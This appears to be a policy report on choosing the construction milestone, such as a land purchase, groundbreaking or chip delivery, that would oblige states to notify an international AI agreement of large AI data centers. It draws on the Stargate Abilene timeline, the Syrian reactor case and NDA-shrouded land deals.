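# Which project milestone should make an AI data center notifiable

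## How an AI data center is built, and why states might want notice of one

An AI data center is a group of buildings that house specialized computer chips, along with the power supply and cooling equipment those chips need. AI companies use these facilities to train their models and then to run them for customers. The biggest sites cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about as much electricity as a city. An international agreement on AI could require states to send a formal message, or notification, to a treaty body or to other states before such sites operate. Its drafters would have to set a size threshold and pick a trigger, meaning the event in a construction project that starts the duty to notify. The trigger could be the purchase of land, the first delivery of power, or any of several datable events (milestones) in between. The first and last of these may be years apart, and the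 choice among them depends on how companies build data centers.

### What stands on the site

A standard Nvidia server rack, a cabinet just over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data center construction through satellite images and permits. Fans can't remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it into the air. Electricity comes from the public grid, a power plant on the site (often gas turbines), or both, with diesel generators as backup.

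A data center's size can be given as IT power, which counts only the computing equipment, or as facility power, which adds cooling and everything else on the site. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Epoch AI article also gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. Because this hardware arrives last and makes up about two thirds of the cost, a developer can own land, hold permits and put up walls before most of the money is spent.

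### Who takes part

Several companies usually share the work. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the energy infrastructure company Lancium owns the land. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, describes its role as only finding the site and providing the power infrastructure. Lancium leases part of the campus to the developer Crusoe, which constructs the buildings. For the first phase, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. The site connects to the Texas grid, and GE Vernova and Caterpillar supply gas turbines for a power plant next to the buildings, according to Cleanview's project profile, *Stargate Abilene*. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

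Other projects involve fewer companies. In Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary builds and operates the site, SoftBank will own the hardware, and OpenAI is again the user, according to Epoch AI's survey of the seven American Stargate sites, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

The division of labor matters for a notification rule because a state can only pass on what somebody on its territory tells it, and no single participant necessarily knows everything. The landowner may not know which chips will arrive, and the utility knows how much power the site will draw but perhaps not what the power is for. The tenant can also stay unnamed for a long time. Months after construction began at Abilene, the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024) still described the future occupant only as a Fortune 100 company. The chain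 of companies can change, too. Under the original plan, Oracle would have leased the site and passed it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*.

### The usual order of milestones

A project normally starts with site control, which means a legal right to use the land through ownership, a lease or an option to buy. The developer asks the local utility for a power connection, often at about the same time, and applies for building, water and air-quality permits. At some point the company's board or its backers formally commit the money, a step called the final investment decision. Orders go out for long-lead equipment, such as transformers, turbines, generators and chillers, which takes many months or years to arrive. Groundbreaking follows, usually with land clearing or excavation.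 Crews put up the shell, fit out the interior and connect the cooling. Energization, the first supply of power to the facility or one phase of it, allows technicians to test the racks, and the chips start running soon afterwards.

There are few statistics on the early part of this sequence. Epoch AI measures build time from the first visible clearing or construction, which it dates from satellite images or local permits, so its figures leave out any time between a land deal and groundbreaking. The wait for grid power is better documented. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites an American average of four years, taken from the property firm JLL, between a developer's first request and the date the utility can deliver power. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven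 years on average. Large power transformers take two to four years from most manufacturers, while the shell of a building takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. A developer who depends on the grid therefore has to file the request, and often order the transformers, well before breaking ground. Otherwise the building could be finished before it has power, a risk Lovely warns contractors about.

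Developers of the biggest AI sites often avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use their own gas plants, and for two of them, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Epoch AI lists on-site gas as the only power source. Developers might never request a grid connection for these sites, though that request would be the earliest filing at many others.

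The record is better from groundbreaking onward. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, reaching one gigawatt of facility power took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. That range deserves some caution because it covered only large American campuses, several of which had not yet reached a gigawatt, and the low end was xAI's own projection of 12 months for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Later projects do not look faster. Five of the other Stargate sites, with planned capacities of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts, began construction between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projects that all five will be completed in the last quarter of 2028, roughly three years after they began. Their first buildings should be ready much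 sooner, and the developer in Shackelford County expected to hand over its first in late 2026.

The fast extreme is xAI's first Colossus cluster, which the company installed in an existing factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI notes that xAI reportedly finished the job in 122 days after being told it would take two years. The starting point for that count isn't stated, so it may leave out the search for a building and the purchase of the chips. Such projects are rare, but they matter to treaty drafters because a company that converts a factory has no land to clear or shell to build, and may already have some electrical service. A rule triggered by groundbreaking could therefore miss the project altogether, and a rule requiring six months' notice would have required xAI to give it before the 122 days began.

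Permits do not always come first either. xAI may have deployed gas turbines before it received permits for them, according to the same primer.

### Stargate Abilene, from site control to full capacity

The Abilene campus began as a Lancium data center project, which Taylor County and the city approved in December 2021. It would draw on wind and solar power and host Bitcoin mining, among other things, according to Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). In June 2024 the local authorities amended their agreements with Lancium to allow more development, but the announcement did not mention Crusoe or AI (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024). Crusoe (2024) made its own plan public a month later. On the same day in March 2025, Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) announced the approval of up to eight buildings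 and Crusoe announced that work had begun on the second phase, which added six buildings, in a release carried in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025).

The table lists these dates alongside the construction record. Its third column shows the months from each event to the start of operation in Building 1, which is the warning time a notification on that day would have given.

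| Date | Event | Months before first operation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not announced | Lancium gains control of the land | Unknown | None |
| December 21, 2021 | County and city announce approval of a campus of about 800 acres | 45 | Development Corporation of Abilene |
| 2022 | Lancium's 200 MW substation goes up (expanded in 2024) | 33 to 45 | Epoch AI |
| Not announced | Crusoe signs its lease for about 90 acres (made public November 19, 2024) | Unknown | Development Corporation of Abilene |
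| Not announced | Final investment decision; request for grid connection; order for the chips | Unknown | None |
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 16 | Epoch AI |
| July 18, 2024 | Crusoe announces the 200 MW first phase | 14 | Crusoe |
| October 15, 2024 | Crusoe announces $3.4 billion in joint-venture financing | 11 | Crusoe |
| December 2024 | First building shell complete; Crusoe orders ten gas turbines | 9 | Cleanview |
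| January 2025 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for on-site generation | 8 | Cleanview |
| March 18, 2025 | Crusoe announces the start of work on six more buildings | 6 | insideHPC |
| June 2025 | Oracle begins to deliver chip racks; Crusoe orders 19 more turbines | 3 | Epoch AI; Cleanview |
| Not announced | First supply of power to Building 1 | Unknown | None |
| About September 26, 2025 | Building 1 in full operation | 0 | Epoch AI |
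| About December 24, 2025 | Building 2 in full operation | After | Epoch AI |
| About May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation (estimate) | After | Epoch AI |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle reports delivery of six of the eight buildings | After | Epoch AI |
| November 1, 2026 | All eight buildings in operation, 824 MW of IT power (estimate) | After | Epoch AI |

The missing dates include some that matter for writing a rule. The companies did not announce the land acquisition or the final investment decision, and county deed records might provide a date only for the acquisition. The date of first power is also uncertain. Cleanview says the first phase was energized in September 2025, when Crusoe declared it live. But racks had been arriving since June, and technicians need electricity to test them, so some power probably reached the building over the summer.

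The events also did not follow the textbook order. Crusoe announced its financing four and a half months after the land clearing, and the known turbine orders and the air permit application came after that. The financing may have been decided before it was announced, and somebody must have committed enough money in May 2024 to send in the excavators. Construction of the second phase had also begun by the time the law firm Husch Blackwell reported that Crusoe had reached financial close on it. Power infrastructure came early, with Lancium's first substation on the site about two years before anyone cleared land for an AI building.

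At Abilene, the first shell was complete about six months after land clearing, a third of the time that Lovely gives as the American norm, but it took roughly another nine months for Building 1 to be in full operation. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which would have given a date several months too early for Abilene.

The project also fell behind forecasts. Crusoe had expected to energize the first phase in the first half of 2025 and complete the second in mid-2026, and Epoch AI had forecast one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. In September the six delivered buildings represented 75 percent of a 1.2-gigawatt campus, or about 0.9 gigawatts, so the site could pass one gigawatt only with the last two. If the November estimate is right, reaching one gigawatt took 29 months from land clearing. Epoch AI based that estimate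 on the pace of work on an earlier building, and Oracle gave no date for the last two.

By then the campus had been training and running models for more than a year while crews worked on the remaining buildings. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether such a site requires one notification or several. The expansion plans also changed. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand at Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and that Microsoft then took up an adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe.

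### What advance notice is for

Notice gives other states time to act before the chips start running. They can ask who will own the hardware, who will use it and for what. They can arrange for inspectors to visit, agree on monitoring equipment and install it. They can also object through whatever procedure the agreement provides while the owner can still change the plan at a tolerable cost.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing complies with the rules, and that no large-scale computing is going undeclared. Notifications would help with both. Inspectors would know which sites to visit, and they could check a large, unexplained building against the list of notified sites to see whether it might be an undeclared facility.

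It is less clear how much lead time monitoring needs. Baker and colleagues consider devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, and security features inside the chips. Owners could add some of these to a working data center, which weakens the case for early notice. But somebody has to manufacture and install the sensors, insecure chips might need replacing, and much of the technology does not exist yet. An owner is also more likely to accept new hardware in server halls that customers do not yet depend on.

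Epoch AI uses satellite images to find and measure data centers by their chillers, which are hard to miss at a gigawatt site. But its primer acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the chips once a building is finished. A notification could identify the user and the purpose, and it could arrive before there is anything to photograph. Baker and colleagues also point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A state that skipped a notification would then be in breach however the chips were used, so its rivals would not have to prove misuse.

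Giving notice would cause companies to lose some secrecy, which the unnamed tenant at Abilene suggests they value highly. Earlier notice would expose more of their commercial plans.

### International notice duties at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement appears to oblige states to notify one another of planned AI data centers. The agreements and initiatives of 2026 deal with related matters. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Governments would use such a channel to discuss incidents and risks, not to register construction sites, but a notice duty between the two largest builders would most plausibly start in talks of this kind.

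Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). A standing body like this could in principle receive notifications. Officials from the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which targets the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

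Two other efforts concern data centers directly, but neither binds states. Forty mayors endorsed a pact on how developers build and run data centers in cities, with attention to electricity, water and land (McDermott and Delgado, 2026, *40 mayors worldwide endorse a pact to shape data center development*). A United Nations initiative asks AI companies to disclose more about their effects on energy and water, but participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS.

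The legislation that Anthropic's chief executive outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rests on five principles, from risk assessments to limits on the speed of AI development, and none is about building data centers. Two published treaty drafts come closer to addressing construction: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Both were written to prevent the creation of AI far beyond human ability. The second would let only its parties own or operate certain AI chips and infrastructure, under international supervision, and supervisors would have to know about a facility before they could supervise it.

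## What makes one notification point better than another

At Abilene, a notification sent when the local authorities approved the campus would have given 45 months' warning, but at that stage the site was meant partly for Bitcoin mining. A notification sent when Oracle began delivering racks would have left little doubt about the building's purpose, but it would have given only three months to act. Most possible triggers fall between these extremes, and drafters have to decide how much certainty to give up for more time.

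### Four tests

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that verification should ideally provide "early and reliable warning signs". They call a warning early if other states learn of a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable if those states are very likely to learn of it at all. Baker and colleagues compared verification methods on similar criteria, including how likely they are to catch a violation quickly and how often they raise false alarms. These criteria need some adapting for notification points, because most notifications would come from states that are following the rules.

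One test of a milestone is how much warning time it gives before the AI chips start running. Another is its completion probability, the share of projects reaching the milestone that become operating AI data centers large enough for the agreement to cover. Earlier milestones give more warning but usually have a lower completion probability, because developers drop or repurpose some projects along the way.

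A notification point is also better if outsiders can date it without the builder's help. Otherwise, other states have to take the builder's word that a notification was on time.

The remaining test is how easily a developer can disguise, postpone or skip the event. A developer can disguise a land purchase by using a shell company, or skip land clearing by converting a factory, as xAI did. Developers have a reason not to postpone an event if doing so would also delay the data center. Putting off an order for transformers may push back the opening date, while putting off a groundbreaking ceremony does not.

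### Two kinds of false alarm

A notification turns out to be a false alarm if the developer abandons the project or builds something other than a covered AI data center, such as a warehouse, a Bitcoin mine or an ordinary data center.

Abandoned projects create fairly little work for a treaty body, which can close the file when the developer withdraws or when satellite images still show an empty field some years later. The burden falls more on the developer, which has told foreign governments where it hoped to build and gained nothing from it. A state could also abuse the system by notifying dozens of speculative sites to make its serious projects harder to pick out.

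A building with another purpose takes more work to check because it may also have large chillers and its own substation. Someone has to look inside, perhaps more than once, since the owner could install AI chips later. If a rule let inspectors remove a site from the list because of its original purpose, it would also need a way to put the site back if that purpose changed, as it did at Abilene.

A later trigger catches steadily fewer projects that will be abandoned, but it excludes unrelated buildings such as warehouses only if it is a milestone they never reach. Warehouses also need land, permits and foundations. Baker and colleagues rate high-end AI chips as relatively specialized, electricity as somewhat specialized in some cases, and water as not specialized at all. A very large power request should therefore screen out more unrelated buildings than a water permit would, and an order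 for AI chips should screen out nearly all of them.

### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the completion probability. Out of every 100 projects that reach the milestone, 100*p* become covered facilities and the rest are false alarms, so the number of false alarms per real facility is

(1 − *p*) / *p*

The number of false alarms per real facility is nine when *p* is 0.1, four when it is 0.2, one when it is 0.5 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore removes five false alarms per real facility, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only about a seventh of one. Drafters gain a lot by excluding the most speculative projects, but very little more by waiting until projects are nearly certain.

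The other formula concerns time:

useful warning = *T* − *F* − *R*

*T* is the time from the milestone to first operation, *F* is the time the rule allows for filing, and *R* is the time other states need to respond, for instance with an inspection. If *T* is shorter than *F* and *R* combined, the chips start running before the response is complete.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 projects reach an early trigger, the signing of an option to buy land. Twenty become covered AI data centers, 20 become other buildings, and developers abandon 60. A late trigger, the delivery of liquid-cooling equipment, occurs in only 25 of the same projects: the 20 AI data centers, four scientific computing centers and one project that its developer then abandons. The rule allows one month for filing, and other states need six months to respond.

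| Invented example | Early trigger: option on land | Late trigger: delivery of cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 100 | 25 |
| Covered AI data centers | 20 | 20 |
| Abandoned projects | 60 | 1 |
| Buildings with another purpose | 20 | 4 |
| Completion probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| False alarms per real facility | 4 | 0.25 |
| Months from milestone to operation | 36 | 10 |
| Useful warning in months | 36 − 1 − 6 = 29 | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 |

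On these numbers, the late trigger looks attractive because it leaves three months to spare and produces five false alarms instead of 80. The extra 26 months from the early trigger would help mainly if other states wanted to object while the owner could still change the plan cheaply.

The result is sensitive to the response time, however. If the monitoring equipment has to be manufactured first, stretching the response to 12 months, the late trigger's useful warning falls to minus three months, while the early trigger still leaves 23. Construction time matters just as much. A project that takes 122 days from the trigger to operation, the reported time for xAI's first Colossus cluster, would also be about three months short with the original six-month response. Drafters should probably apply the formula to the fastest plausible project as well as the typical one, since states most want warning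 of a rival that is building quickly. Construction delays matter less because they lengthen the warning, although they make the opening date in the notification wrong.

If the late trigger in the example were groundbreaking instead, all 20 of the other buildings would reach it too, so the completion probability could not exceed 0.5 even if developers finished every project that broke ground.

### Plans, contracts and excavations

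An agreement could require notice based on a state of mind (the company plans to build), a legal commitment (it signs a contract) or a physical fact (it starts to dig).

A plan comes earliest, but it has no clear date. It takes shape over months of meetings, and a company can say, perhaps truthfully, that it is still weighing its options. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), faced a related difficulty with a reactor that Syria had built in secret. He said that "intentions cannot be judged", but that the reactor's configuration suited the production of material for weapons, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

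A contract normally has a date, and at least two parties hold a copy. Lenders and lawyers may also have one, so investigators can ask several sources. But outsiders usually can't see it. Crusoe's lease at Abilene, for example, became public nearly six months after land clearing began. Lawyers can also structure a deal to avoid triggering notification. If the rule applies to binding purchases, the parties can sign an option or make the purchase conditional on a permit. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, but they list shell companies as a way around this.

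An excavation is harder to redate than a contract. Epoch AI already dates construction from satellite images, and a foreign government could do the same with its own satellites. The digging must have started between the last image of undisturbed ground and the first image of a hole, and frequent images can narrow that gap to days or weeks. The builder could try to hide the site. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water and placing the data center inside a power plant. All of these cost much more than rewording a contract.

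The drawbacks of a physical trigger are that it comes later and that a hole in the ground does not show what will be built there. Some milestones combine a decision with tangible evidence of it. A final investment decision, for example, normally produces board minutes and loan agreements.

### Why a missing notice can be evidence

A state that intends to cheat might simply not send a notification. The duty could still help against such a state, by the following argument:

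1. The agreement obliges each state to notify every covered facility by a defined milestone.
2. A state that wants a facility for a forbidden purpose must either notify it or keep it secret.
3. If the state notifies, inspectors know where to look, and the state has to hide the misuse inside a building that others are monitoring.
4. If the state keeps the facility secret, it is in breach once the deadline passes, whatever the chips are doing.
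5. Other states can prove that an unnotified facility exists more easily than they can prove a forbidden purpose.
6. The duty therefore makes cheating riskier in either case.

The idea has a precedent in arms control. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) proposed giving each side as many tags as it was allowed weapons. Inspectors who count weapons can rarely be sure that the total exceeds the limit, but a single untagged weapon would be prima facie evidence of a violation. A notification would work like a tag for a data center, although a notification agreement need not limit how many data centers a state may have.

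Fetter and Garwin also note that tags are useful only if somebody has a chance of seeing an untagged item, a limit that applies to data centers too. In one of their calculations, a state hides 100 untagged missiles, each inspection covers one percent of the deployment area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding any missile in the part they search. Four inspections a year would then have an 80 percent chance of exposing the violation within two years. With only one hidden missile, the chance falls below two percent. A violator in AI might need only one or a few large sites, so random searches would be a poor way to find them. Data centers are easier to find in other ways, because buildings stay in one place and satellites can cover a whole country.

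Experts disagree about how easily other states could find a secret data center. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track AI chips through the supply chain, partly because covert data centers may be hard to detect. They also expect advances in distributed training, which splits work on one model across many data centers, to make small sites more useful for cheating. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and customer records could help trace the rest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The argument from missing notice is therefore convincing for a gigawatt campus with rows of chillers, but much weaker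 for a few thousand chips in an existing building.

### The Syrian reactor

The fifth premise, that a missing notice is easier to prove than a forbidden purpose, was tested in Syria. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) records that in June 2008 the agency's head told its board of an allegation that the building had been a reactor that was not yet operating and held no nuclear material. Syria could still have owed a declaration, because the IAEA's safeguards glossary includes facilities under construction in its definition of an undeclared facility.

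In June 2011, the IAEA board found that Syria had breached its safeguards agreement through undeclared construction and failure to provide design information (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2011). The board also expressed doubt that Syria's nuclear program was entirely peaceful, but it did not have to prove that Syria wanted a bomb.

The IAEA did have to establish what the Syrian building was. It concluded only that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and many states objected that this was too weak for a finding of non-compliance. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reports that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers added the qualification. The non-compliance resolution passed by 17 votes to 6 (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*), with 11 abstentions (Naharnet). Russia and China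 voted against it, so Hibbs expected no action from the Security Council.

Better evidence arrived only after Syria's government fell and its successor let inspectors in. Murphy (2026) reports that in 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction and that Syria should have declared it. The agency also accounted for about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. By then the matter had been outstanding for fifteen years, according to the United Kingdom's statement to the board (Farrey, 2026).

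The case only partly supports the premise. The board reached a finding without proving a purpose, but it took nearly four years from the bombing, which is longer than most large AI data centers take to build. Some of that delay was particular to Syria, which had stopped cooperating over a building that no longer existed. A working data center would be easier to examine, but other states would still have to show that it was very likely a covered AI data center, and the owner could say that it held ordinary servers. Fetter and Garwin illustrate the same problem with an untagged man in uniform who turns out to be a police officer. Drafters could define covered facilities by features visible from outside, such as cooling capacity. That would make a breach easier to prove but cause more false alarms from buildings with other purposes.

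### Proving that the deadline has passed

Other states can prove a breach from a missing notice without knowing exactly when the trigger occurred. They need to show only that the deadline has passed, and a later event can do that. In Syria, the reactor was nearly complete, so any duty to give notice before construction had plainly come due. Similarly, if excavators are digging foundations for a large data center campus, somebody must already have decided to build it.

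The objection has more force early in a project. Suppose digging in the invented example starts 20 months before operation. An honest state reports the option on the land and gives 29 months of useful warning. An evasive state could keep the option secret, claim to have signed it on the day digging began, and use the month allowed for filing, which would leave 20 − 1 − 6 = 13 months. Unless a whistleblower or a leaked document exposes the real date, an early trigger that nobody can observe gives more warning than the first visible event only if the state is honest.

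A missing notice might also count as evidence of a forbidden purpose. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, when a state refuses to cooperate, others may presume that it has broken the underlying rule. For data centers, that presumption would be stronger if the trigger were easy to recognize, because fewer honest builders would fail to notify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 honest projects for every secret one. If honest builders missed one notification in 50, other states that found every unnotified site would find two honest mistakes for each secret project. If the trigger were vague and builders missed one in ten, they would find ten.

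Even with a clear trigger, other states will often have evidence of a violation that falls short of proof. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly forceful responses. The inspecting side could first request clarification, then focus its investigation on the suspect site, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. Partial penalties could deter a state from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

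Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a breach would help. Hibbs argues that the lack of a common definition of non-compliance encouraged states to vote on Syria for political reasons, but also warns that a strict definition could show cheats what they can get away with. A breach would also cost much less to correct if other states found the site before the chips arrived. They could then ask the owner to hold back the delivery, which would interrupt no customers, whereas switching off a working cluster has a high economic cost.

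## Buying or leasing the land

Site control, meaning the right to use the land, is often the earliest milestone with a documented date. A developer can get that right in several ways, which may happen months or years apart on a single site, so a rule has to specify which ones trigger notification.

### Which deals give control

A letter of intent sets out the terms that a developer and a landowner hope to agree on. It usually binds neither side, except perhaps to keep the talks secret, so it gives the developer no control over the land. An option does give control, because the developer pays a fee and the owner must then sell at an agreed price if the developer asks before a deadline. A long lease gives possession for decades in exchange for rent. In a purchase, the parties sign a contract, and weeks or months later, at the closing, the seller hands over a deed that transfers ownership.

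The table shows what outsiders can usually find in American county records.

| Deal | What the developer gets | Public record | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | A chance to negotiate | None | Never |
| Option | The right to buy until a deadline | Sometimes a short memorandum | When the parties choose, if at all |
| Long lease | Possession for decades | Often a memorandum that leaves out the rent | Usually soon after signing, sometimes much later |
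| Purchase | Ownership | A deed | Usually within days of the closing |

Counties keep these records mainly to protect buyers. A buyer can delay recording a deed and the deed will still bind the seller, but the buyer risks losing the land to someone who later buys it in good faith.

A broad definition would start the duty on the first day a developer, or anyone acting for it, owns the site, leases it or can require the owner to sell or lease it. That covers options and signed purchase contracts, which outsiders normally can't date. A narrower definition would count only ownership and leases. It would give some months less warning, but anyone could check the date, at least for purchases. Either definition should also cover a developer that buys the company owning the land, since the deed would not change.

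### The case for using the deed

Land deals come early. Lancium probably controlled the Abilene site by the time of the local approval, 45 months before operation.

The date on a recorded deed also comes from a county clerk rather than the builder. Few other early milestones leave such a lasting record. An inspector who becomes suspicious of a building years later can still look up the date, so other states would not have to notice the purchase when it happened.

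A large purchase also suggests that the buyer is serious. OpenAI paid $773.6 million for land in Effingham County, Georgia, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Paid $773.6 Million for Effingham County Land, Records Show*. But the purchase did not guarantee a data center. The county tabled the site plan, and opponents asked a judge to void the land deal.

### Land that may never hold a data center

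Developers often practice land banking, acquiring land to hold for later use or resale. They can afford to because land is a small part of the cost of a data center. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, developers spent at least $125 million on more than 1,500 acres around a 672-acre project, according to Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026). The data center is a $15 billion project, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers*, so the land cost less than one percent of that.

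Options are cheaper still, and a developer can take them on several sites while planning to build on only one. If it holds options on *k* sites, the completion probability is at most 1/*k*, and the rule produces at least *k* − 1 false alarms for each real facility. Four options would mean three false alarms even if the developer never abandoned a project. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower definition.

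There appear to be no statistics on how many land deals end in a working AI data center, but figures from Pennsylvania give a rough indication. *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) reports that public databases listed over 100 proposed projects in the state. Developers of 58 projects had discussed permits with the state's environmental regulator, 15 had applied for at least one, and five had every permit they needed for a first phase. If 100 projects had triggered a notification and only those 15 were built, there would be between five and six false alarms for each real facility. The true ratio could be lower, since some projects may be too new to have applied for permits, or higher, since the count omits land deals that never became public proposals.

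A land purchase also reveals little about what the land will be used for. The Real Deal's *SoftBank tied to detail-sparse land purchase in Milam County* (June 2026) reported that entities linked to SoftBank had bought 4,709 acres in the Texas county where the company is building a Stargate site. Few details were available on the purpose of the purchase.

Acreage is also a poor guide to a project's size. By Wisconsin Watch's figures, Meta's $1 billion project in Beaver Dam covers 520 acres, so it costs about $2 million an acre, compared with about $22 million an acre at Port Washington. Some of the difference may be spare land for later phases, but an outsider could not tell that from a deed.

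### Hidden buyers

NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reported that three men offered a family in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for a 250-acre farm, 35 times what the owner had paid. They would not name the buyer unless the family signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. Quartz (2026) describes this as the standard way to acquire data center land in the United States. Buyers usually combine NDAs with shell companies, which exist mainly to hold property or sign contracts under an unfamiliar name.

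Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people, is one of the better-documented cases. Wisconsin Watch found that the city's development corporation signed an NDA on December 1, 2023, with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. The agreement mentioned only a "project" and barred the corporation from disclosing that it existed. In July 2024 the city council approved an agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC, at a meeting whose agenda and minutes did not mention a data center. The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025 without naming the company. A news report linked Meta to the project that April, and Meta confirmed its role in December, two years after the NDA.

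Balloonist also signed an NDA with the city of Menomonie in February 2024 for a proposed data center, which the mayor put on hold in September 2025. The same shell company was therefore involved in one data center that is under construction and another that may never be built.

In a similar case in Piqua, Ohio, city officials confirmed that an NDA prevented them from naming the owner of the developer, J5 LLC. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified the owner as Meta. Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, so its reporting on public companies warrants some caution.

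Learning the buyer's name does not always help. In *Company involved in land purchase at I-81/581 interchange in Roanoke County identified*, Verrelli (2026) reports that little was known about Clearview Dynamics, the company identified as the buyer of a site in Roanoke County, Virginia.

How much this matters for a treaty depends on who has to spot the purchase. An honest developer would notify even if it bought through a shell company, and the deed would still show when the land changed hands. But outsiders would lose the chance to recognize the purchase when it happened. Some non-disclosure agreements also threaten the later evidence. One in Alabama required city officials to destroy records, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*.

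### State limits on secrecy in 2026

*US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen American states introduced bills against data center NDAs, but that by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure. Business groups opposed many of the bills.

Florida took a smaller step. State law lets economic development agencies keep a company's plans confidential for 12 months, and companies could previously ask for 12 more. Senate Bill 484, in force since July 1, ended that extension for data centers, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484*. The bill did not ban nondisclosure agreements, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Pennsylvania's governor banned them by executive order in August, but the order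 binds only agencies under the governor's authority, MeriTalk (2026) reports. Cities and counties, which often negotiate with developers first, still appear free to sign them.

These measures concern what public bodies may promise, but a New Jersey bill would also cover private land deals. It would prohibit secrecy agreements between developers and property sellers, and applicants would have to attest that nobody had made one, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). The attestation covers the buyer, the buyer's agents and everyone else in the transaction, BillTrack50 (2026) notes, which would make it harder to blame a shell company. The state Senate passed the bill in October, but it is not yet law. The proposed federal AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026, which lists land contracts among several triggers,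 would ban NDAs with local governments, according to the law firm Pashman Stein Walder Hayden.

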